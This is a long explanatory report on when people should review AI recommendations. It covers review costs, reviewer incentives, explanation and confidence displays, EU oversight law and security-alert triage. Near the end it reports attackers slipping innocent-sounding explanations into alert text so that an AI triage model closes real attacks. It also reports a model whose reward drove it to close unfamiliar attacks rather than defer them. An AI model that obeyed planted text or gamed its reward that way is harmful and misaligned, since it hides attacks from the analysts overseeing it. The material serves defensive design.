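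A person who reviews every AI draft can't work faster than they can review, however good the AI is. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this limit from OpenAI's test of AI on real professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, and software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert to assess a draft.

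Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. They count a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to another expert's work, which happened with 39% of GPT-5's drafts. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one, so the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. They also calculate the speed for an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough:

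| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's work | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task, so asking the AI saves time only if more than about 27% of its drafts are good enough. GPT-4o's share was well below that, and an expert who kept asking it for new drafts would take more than twice as long as one who did the task without it.

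These models are now old, and newer ones would pass review more often. But even a perfect draft that appeared instantly would take 109 minutes to review, so the expert could be at most 3.7 times as fast. When OpenAI announced the test, it described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure compares only the AI's running time with the expert's working time.

The limit of 3.7 is probably somewhat too low. The graders ranked at least two pieces of work, which presumably takes longer than reading one. Many employers also review work that people do by hand. If that review takes 109 minutes too, the limit rises to 4.7. But the calculation assumes that review catches every unacceptable draft, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which experts saw in roughly 3% of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work.

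### The break-even cost of an error

When AI makes work faster but less accurate, Lijo weighs the time saved against the extra errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the number of minutes saved for each extra error, and using the AI is worthwhile only if an escaped error does less harm than losing that many minutes.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet they were given looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

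| Group | Correct | Average time | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

For this task, GPT-4 was worth using only if someone could correct a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. A company that has invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than that. The errors might also be hard to notice, because graders who did not know the right answer rated the reasoning of consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, even when their recommendation was wrong.

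Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) blames over-reliance on the AI. That is plausible, but consultants who judged GPT-4's reliability accurately might also have checked little if a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. Lijo points out that the published data can't separate these explanations. On other tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality.

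The same calculation works for Bono's phishing trial. If the agent is 80% accurate and closes every email it classifies as harmless, then for every 100 emails the analyst saves about three hours but misses about one more malicious email. Checking those emails therefore saves time overall if a missed one takes more than about three hours to deal with on average, or six and a half using Bono's adjusted estimate of the difference in missed emails. Both figures are rough because that difference could be due to chance. Many malicious emails do no damage, but one stolen password can easily take a team more than a day to deal with.

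### When the reviewer does not bear the cost

So far, the reviewer has counted all the time lost to an undetected error, no matter who loses it. Suppose instead that the organisation loses 600 minutes to an error but the reviewer loses only 60, in embarrassment and explanations. If finding an error still takes 5 minutes and repairing it takes 10, the reviewer's threshold for checking is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer therefore gains nothing by checking. Without the check, the organisation loses an average of 60 minutes per draft instead of 18, even though the reviewer knows exactly how often the AI is wrong.

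A reviewer who loses less from an escaped error than it takes to repair one is better off not finding it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict more generally. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. A small change in the worker's skill or in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly between these options. A better AI can therefore make the results worse, because someone who did the work well by hand but is poor at checking may now find it easier to pass on whatever the AI produces. Overrating the AI makes this more likely, but it can happen without any bias or misjudgment.

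Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one radiologist's records. The radiologist got 17 of 38 cases fully right without AI and 15 with it, but took about a third less time with AI. They calculate that the radiologist caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The difference of two cases is much too small to confirm the model.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An employer could pay reviewers for accurate work, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". In an invented example, a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at $5 and catches 90% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $56 to make the effort worthwhile.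 The minimum bonus rises to $556 at an error rate of 1%, and to more than $5,500 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every output, since most are correct even if nobody checks them.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, even random spot checks, targets for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers become more expensive without limit as AI errors disappear.

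The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive as a bonus, and a careful reviewer would seldom pay it. Courts fine lawyers for false citations, but few security analysts could pay for a breach, and a large fine would give them a reason to hide their mistakes. The models also leave out professional pride and conscience, which make many people check carefully without a bonus. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's work, warns that such norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

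Because vigilance is costly, a firm may delay using better AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept some failures. It may even prefer a less reliable system because that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*), in which a firm that needs human effort invests less in the AI's reliability.

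### Ways to pay for checking

The simplest remedy is to make each check take less effort. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the invented example, cutting the cost of effort from $5 to $1 also cuts the necessary bonus by 80%.

A smaller bonus can also be enough if the AI's errors fall in a predictable group of alerts. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 1,000 alerts, all among 50 logins from abroad. The error rate among those logins is 20%, so a bonus of about $28 is enough to make checking them worthwhile, and analysts can skip the other 950 alerts. If the same 10 errors could be anywhere, the bonus would have to be $556.

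Employers can also pay for the checking itself. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding verification leads more workers to check, provided the employer can observe it. A SOC can record whether an analyst opened the log search behind a recommendation, but not whether the analyst thought about the results. Paying for recorded checks could easily lead analysts to open searches without thinking about what they show.

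Yin and colleagues propose instead that the employer plant errors in some of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and reviewers catch 90% of these errors, a bonus of $111 makes the $5 check worthwhile for the reviewer. The employer then pays about $5 per output on average, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own.

The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected, because these look exactly like real ones. They tested the scheme in simulations, not on people, and assumed how reviewers would respond to the bonus. In a SOC, someone would also have to make sure that a planted recommendation to close an alert never led to a real attack being dismissed. If 5% of alerts had planted errors, analysts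 would have 50 to find in every 1,000 alerts, on top of perhaps a handful of real errors.

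## What should the reviewer be shown?

Reviewers need evidence that makes a wrong answer easy to recognise. Explanations of how the AI reached its answer mostly haven't done this, and a persuasive explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer often makes them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it takes time, can be unpopular and makes them reject some good advice too.

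### Why a good reason can mislead

An explanation usually gives the AI's reasons for its answer, but the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right. Suppose the agent recommends closing the alert about the lecturer's laptop because the traffic looks like software updates. That reason would sound just as sensible if an intruder had disguised stolen files as update traffic.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation made people trust a recommendation more, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People take an explanation as confirmation if it matches what they expect, and if it doesn't, they often find it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the recommendation.

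Fluent explanations from language models may strengthen this effect. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) reports that 17 of 22 professionals interviewed worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. One surgeon said a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be noticed, partly through "the uncertainty in their voice". *Augmentation or erosion* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

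### Explanations of biased advice

In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased AI. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Half saw only the AI's predictions, while the others also saw heatmaps showing which parts of each X-ray the AI had relied on.

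The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. As Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and the table shows how this changed:

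| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that gain could easily be due to chance. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model.

Heatmaps have also added little to unbiased advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas it was based on. The second increase was not statistically significant.

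### Explanations people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which may be much faster than finding a path.

The same style of explanation, such as a highlighted passage, can work for one question and fail for another. A reader can confirm an AI's answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But if an AI classifies a film review as favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may be negative overall.

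Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests of explanations by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public.

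Even a poor AI can be useful if the reviewer can verify its answers. Suppose a reviewer who solves 80% of problems alone gets suggestions from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the reviewer can always recognise a right suggestion, they accept the 10% and solve 80% of the rest. The total solved is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82% of problems.

Some explanations let the reviewer only partly verify the AI's answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have an exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show whether another is nearer, and Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Alert triage resembles the three-exit problem because the reviewer has to compare the harmless explanation with a possible attack.

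### Making mistakes cheaper to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI. In five experiments, 731 online participants tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it showed a path to a wrong exit, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

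Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The researchers suggest this is because the highlight saves little effort when people can easily solve the maze themselves, but a lot when they can't.

People accepted more wrong answers with written directions, such as "left, up, right", than with the highlight, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions described the same path as the highlight, but people had to translate each word into a move on the maze. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Both results fit the search model of checking.

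In the most obvious version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But a real AI can't mark its own mistakes this way unless something else detects them. In a SOC, an ordinary program could detect a few kinds of mistake, for example by comparing the hours a log search covered with the time of the alert.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tests a similar idea on language models instead of people. The models looked for vulnerabilities in computer code using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models were more likely to check them.

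Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. For one model, accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 points when a separate step tested each note against the code and showed which ones had failed. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been chance. People may behave differently, but false assurances also did more harm than false alarms in Bono's phishing trial. Claims that something is safe are therefore good candidates for an automatic test before a reviewer sees them.

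### Explanations from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of these formats or to work without AI. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans:

| What the radiologist saw | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
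|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is statistically significant. The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

The last column shows that doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers when it wrote out its steps, which would help doctors even if they did not check its answers.

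Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could matter most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether each answer was right. So the format may help, but probably by less than 12 points.

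Ranked lists look more clearly harmful, although GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses not on it.

### Four explanation styles for security analysts

Rajhans compared explanation styles on simulated security alerts. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 alerts, four in each style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. The styles were:

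- a bar or colour scale showing the AI's confidence
- a written reason of two or three sentences
- a "what if" explanation, such as "if the address were not on a threat list, this alert would have lower priority", sometimes with sliders to try other values
- a confidence bar with a written reason that participants could open

| | Confidence | Written reason | "What if" | Confidence and optional reason |
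|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The last two styles were significantly more accurate than the first two, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Participants called the combined style "layered, not overwhelming". The "what if" style took the longest and was the most tiring.

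The study can't show which style helps analysts catch mistakes. Its AI recommendations came from a fixed, GPT-based template of rules, and Rajhans does not report how many of them were wrong. If nearly all were right, the most successful style may just have persuaded the most people to agree. Trust rose along with accuracy, which fits that explanation. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it measures how much people said they trusted the AI, not whether their trust matched its reliability.

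It is also surprising that combining the two least accurate styles produced the most accurate one. Letting people choose how much to read may have helped, or the result may be chance, since each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

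Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. For example, the screen can hide the AI's recommendation until reviewers have recorded their own. Parts of medicine and aviation used such steps long before language models, often as checklists.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with 199 people online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

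| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of people with forcing found the ingredient, compared with 72% of people without it, so forcing probably made people ignore some good advice.

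People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Most of the improvement was among people who enjoy difficult thinking, and they liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the plain explanations.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people first assessed tissue samples alone, then moved their answers about halfway towards the AI's answer when they saw it, whether or not that made them more accurate.

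In an experiment on urgent medical decisions, by contrast, people who answered early rarely changed their minds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that when the AI's advice was wrong, participants kept a right answer 29 times and switched to a wrong one twice. But when the advice was right, they kept a wrong answer 51 times and corrected it 15 times. Answering early was optional, so those who did may have been unusually sure of themselves.

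The best order may therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

That trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI second. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's three diagnoses fully matched the clinician's in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. It had been told to reason independently, but it had apparently seen the clinician's answer. An AI giving a second opinion should not see that answer, because its agreement would then mean little.

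### Choosing what to ask

Forcing can also mean asking the reviewer a question about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people worked on writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before accepting the draft, some had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

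The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions had no further benefit and may have done harm. But people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a team that chose a design by asking which one its analysts preferred could pick the weaker one.

Requiring people to approve an AI's output does not guarantee that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people tried a literature review tool that required human approval at several points. Afterwards, 35% still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. The survey measured attitudes after about 15 minutes of use, not whether people checked anything. Several participants asked for clearer links to the evidence.

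Forcing takes time, which limits how widely a SOC can use it. A 30-second wait on each of the 943 recommended closures in the earlier example would add nearly eight hours of work. Asking analysts for a first judgment is practical only if the evidence is already on the screen, so that they don't have to repeat the whole investigation.

### When a stated confidence helps

A confidence figure helps if it tells the reviewer which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent recommends closing 1,000 alerts and is wrong about 10. If it labels every recommendation "99% confident", the figure is right on average but doesn't help an analyst choose which to check. If it labels 900 of them "99.9%", with one error among them, and the other 100 "91%", with nine errors, an analyst who checks only those 100 has a chance to catch nine of the ten errors.

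Confidence figures have had mixed results in experiments. They did as well as explanations in three of the tests that Fok and Weld reviewed. But in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. In the security study, 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely looked at the details.

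A confidence figure misleads when it is as high for the AI's wrong answers as for its right ones. A team can test for this by grouping past verdicts by their stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. High figures are hard to confirm, because checking a label of "99.9%" would take about 3,000 audits with no errors found.

Labels such as "high" are even harder to test. Rajhans argues that simple high and low labels lead to hasty decisions and advises against them. The study's confidence display omitted such labels by design, so the study provides no evidence either way. Rajhans also suggests giving a reason for doubt, such as that the AI has no data on this type of device. The study included no test of this, but a reason would at least show the analyst where to look.

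### One alert, rewritten

Here is an invented recommendation of the kind that is hard to check:

> Close this alert. Confidence: high. The traffic is consistent with routine software updates, which are common on managed devices. The investigation found no evidence of compromise.

The following version gives the analyst something to compare with the records:

For example, a review screen for a security alert could ask the analyst, "Did this laptop download an update, or did someone copy files from it?" It would show that the alert fired at 14:07 and that a lecturer's laptop held the internal address from 13:52 to 15:10. The laptop received 410 MB and sent 3 MB, and the download has the same digital fingerprint as the update its maker published that day. As evidence against an update, the screen would show that one of four threat-intelligence services lists the outside address as suspicious.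 It would link these findings to the address record, traffic log, fingerprint comparison and screenshot. It would also state that the log search covered 13:00 to 15:00, including the time of the alert, and that the laptop's own logs were unavailable. The analyst would answer "update", "something else" or "can't tell". Only then would the screen show that the AI recommends closing the alert, and that analysts fully rechecked 400 of its past closures of update alerts and found 3 wrong.

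The original reason would also fit an attack disguised as an update, so the rewrite replaces it with facts about this laptop that the analyst can verify, as Fok and Weld recommend. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the maker's update, just as the sentence about Ulm shows where Einstein was born. The traffic line helps the analyst compare both explanations, much as someone looking for the nearest exit needs to see more than one path.

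Each fact has its record beside it because people in the maze experiments checked more when they didn't have to translate the explanation first. Analysts at the university SOC also came to rely on drafts that included screenshots of the original pages. The records stay closed until the analyst opens them. This follows the layered style that did best in the security study, though the evidence for that choice is weak.

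"No evidence of compromise" is an assurance, a kind of claim that Bono's analysts and the models tested by Liu and Gao were slow to question. The rewrite lists what the agent searched and what it could not search. An ordinary program should fill in the search line and turn it red if the hours searched don't include the time of the alert. The red line would serve the same purpose as the blue path in the maze.

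The screen shows the AI's verdict last so that the analyst has to form a view first. The AI should write its verdict before the analyst answers so that it doesn't echo the analyst. The screen asks only one question, because Ghosh and colleagues found that two worked no better than one. It does not rank possible attacks, because a ranked list might seem complete. It shows a record of 3 errors in 400 instead of the label "high", which gave the analyst no error rate to compare with the harm a missed attack could do.

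Nobody has tested this version, and it can't prove that the laptop is safe. Three megabytes can hold a large file of stolen passwords, and an intruder could have sent one while a genuine update was downloading. An analyst who realizes this can check the traffic log to see where the three megabytes went.

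## Which recommendations should a person still review?

A person should review a recommendation when a mistake would be serious and the reviewer has a real chance of catching it. In a security operations center (SOC), that usually means every alert the AI escalates, any alert with a high score on a separate risk measure, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing every alert is safer only if analysts have time to read each one properly. European law requires that people be able to oversee some AI systems, but rarely requires them to check each output.

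### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the current text, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to:

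- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

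Knowing about automation bias offers little protection by itself. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who were warned about the AI's error rate still followed its mistakes.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A tool that only sorts security alerts is probably not high-risk, so most SOCs will have to decide for themselves what to review.

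Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Closing an alert seldom has such effects, but suspending the lecturer because of an AI's finding that they had stolen files could.

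A decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if the person who signs it simply follows the AI. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The article remains in force for now but may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises a European Commission proposal to alter that. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped the proposal. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October and that the European Parliament should agree its own in February.

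### Blame without control

A duty to review can leave someone responsible for decisions they had no real chance to change. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, protecting the company that built or bought it. This worry is realistic in security, since half of ISC2's participants said their organisation ultimately holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation turns out badly.

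Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The promise of a human check can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, which helps governments adopt it. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

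Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), argue that the companies that build and deploy AI agents should share the work of oversight. They say that for oversight to be effective, users need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. Many products offer pause buttons and approval prompts, but these are little help to users who can't tell when something has gone wrong.

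In one example, a biology laboratory testing AI agents asked one to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists noticed the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

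Examining the steps can be a lot of work. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. To check how they reached the answer, a user would have had to read 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that deploy agents to insist on access to the records after a failure, and to give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on what they find. Their fieldwork shows convincingly how an output can look right when the method is wrong, but it does not test whether these measures would reduce errors.

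### Why keep the requirement

Abolishing required review would not give reviewers more control. Employers could still blame the analyst on duty, and would have one less reason to pay for enough analysts. When review is a legal duty, reviewers can cite it to ask for more time or better tools. Article 14 also puts obligations on the system's provider, so the burden does not fall entirely on the reviewer.

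People harmed by a wrong decision also need to reach someone who can reverse it. A person refused a loan may know that a debt the AI counted against them belongs to someone else with the same name.

The analysts in the phishing trial caught about half of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared. That rate is too low to rely on but much better than catching none.

Green's objection is strongest where an organisation can satisfy the duty to review by putting a name on a form. The best answer is to keep the duty and require evidence that the review works, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An organisation that cannot show that its review works should have to change it or stop relying on it as a safeguard.

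### When there is too much to read

Reviewing everything is the simplest policy, and for a small queue it may be the best one. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the condition for it to work:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs in a given period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. A security operations center that receives 10,000 alerts a day and needs five minutes for each would need 833 hours of review a day, or more than 100 analysts reviewing alerts for eight hours each. With fewer analysts, some alerts go unread or all get less attention.

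Hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem if the load keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling reviewers' capacity delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. It proposes instead to cap the load that institutions accept for review, measured by things anyone can count, such as pages and references.

The proposal is meant for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A security operations center (SOC) has more control over how many alerts it receives because it writes many of its own detection rules. It can narrow a rule that mostly produces false alarms, although it may then miss an attack that the broader rule would have caught.

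### Choosing cases by risk

When people can't review every recommendation, a risk threshold can select the most dangerous cases for them. The MASAI trial used one to decide which mammograms got a second reader, though a radiologist still read every image. In security, the important question is whether an alert above the threshold goes to a person even when the AI recommends closing it.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI review of security alerts in a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which ones analysts should see. When the model judged every alert, it closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, depending on the model.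 Some of those attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue entirely.

Canale then limited what the model, Gemini 4, could decide. Any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 out of 1 went straight to analysts, as did some rare and severe signals. The model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. This version also had better detection software, which linked signals from related people, devices and programs.

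| | Three simulated periods | Three new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks whose fate depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks the model removed from the queue | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Better alerts helped more than the limits on risk and confidence. In one comparison, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection software and 67% with the better software, with the same number of false alarms. The limits on risk and confidence together saved four attacks across the first three periods and added 2.5 false alarms a day, which is probably a good trade for most SOCs.

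A risk score also reflects the attacks its designers had in mind. Canale left some types of attack out when tuning the full system, and the system detected only 17% of attacks of those types. If an attack sets off no alert, an analyst won't receive it for review, whatever the threshold.

A risk score can help against attackers who try to mislead the model. An attacker controls some of the text in an alert, such as the command that started a program, and can add an innocent explanation. One successful example described a debugging tool as "authorized by the SRE team for a production hotfix". When a smaller Gemini model judged every alert, attackers who could see its verdict and try again got 56% of the targeted cases closed within eight attempts. They failed in all seven cases they tried against the full system. Seven cases is a small sample, but a false explanation can't change a risk score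 that ignores it.

### Letting the AI ask for help

The AI can also decide when to pass a case to a person, which researchers call deferral. The team then doesn't need to write a risk rule, but the AI has to detect when it might be wrong and have an incentive to hand over the case.

An experiment by Canale shows how easily the reason can be wrong. A small model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack, and got nothing for sending an analyst a false alarm. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are:

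- for closing it, (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p
- for sending it to an analyst, 0.5p

Closing therefore earns a higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. In all six training runs, the share of attacks of unfamiliar types that the model closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but did not test it directly.

A 40% threshold is far too high for a security operations center (SOC). In the search model of checking, the threshold was about 0.08% if a missed attack would take up 100 hours of work.

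The model's stated confidence did not help either. Its training examples all gave a confidence of 0.9, so it gave 0.9 for every answer. Before using deferral, a team should check that the AI makes errors more often in the cases it calls uncertain.

### Having a second AI check first

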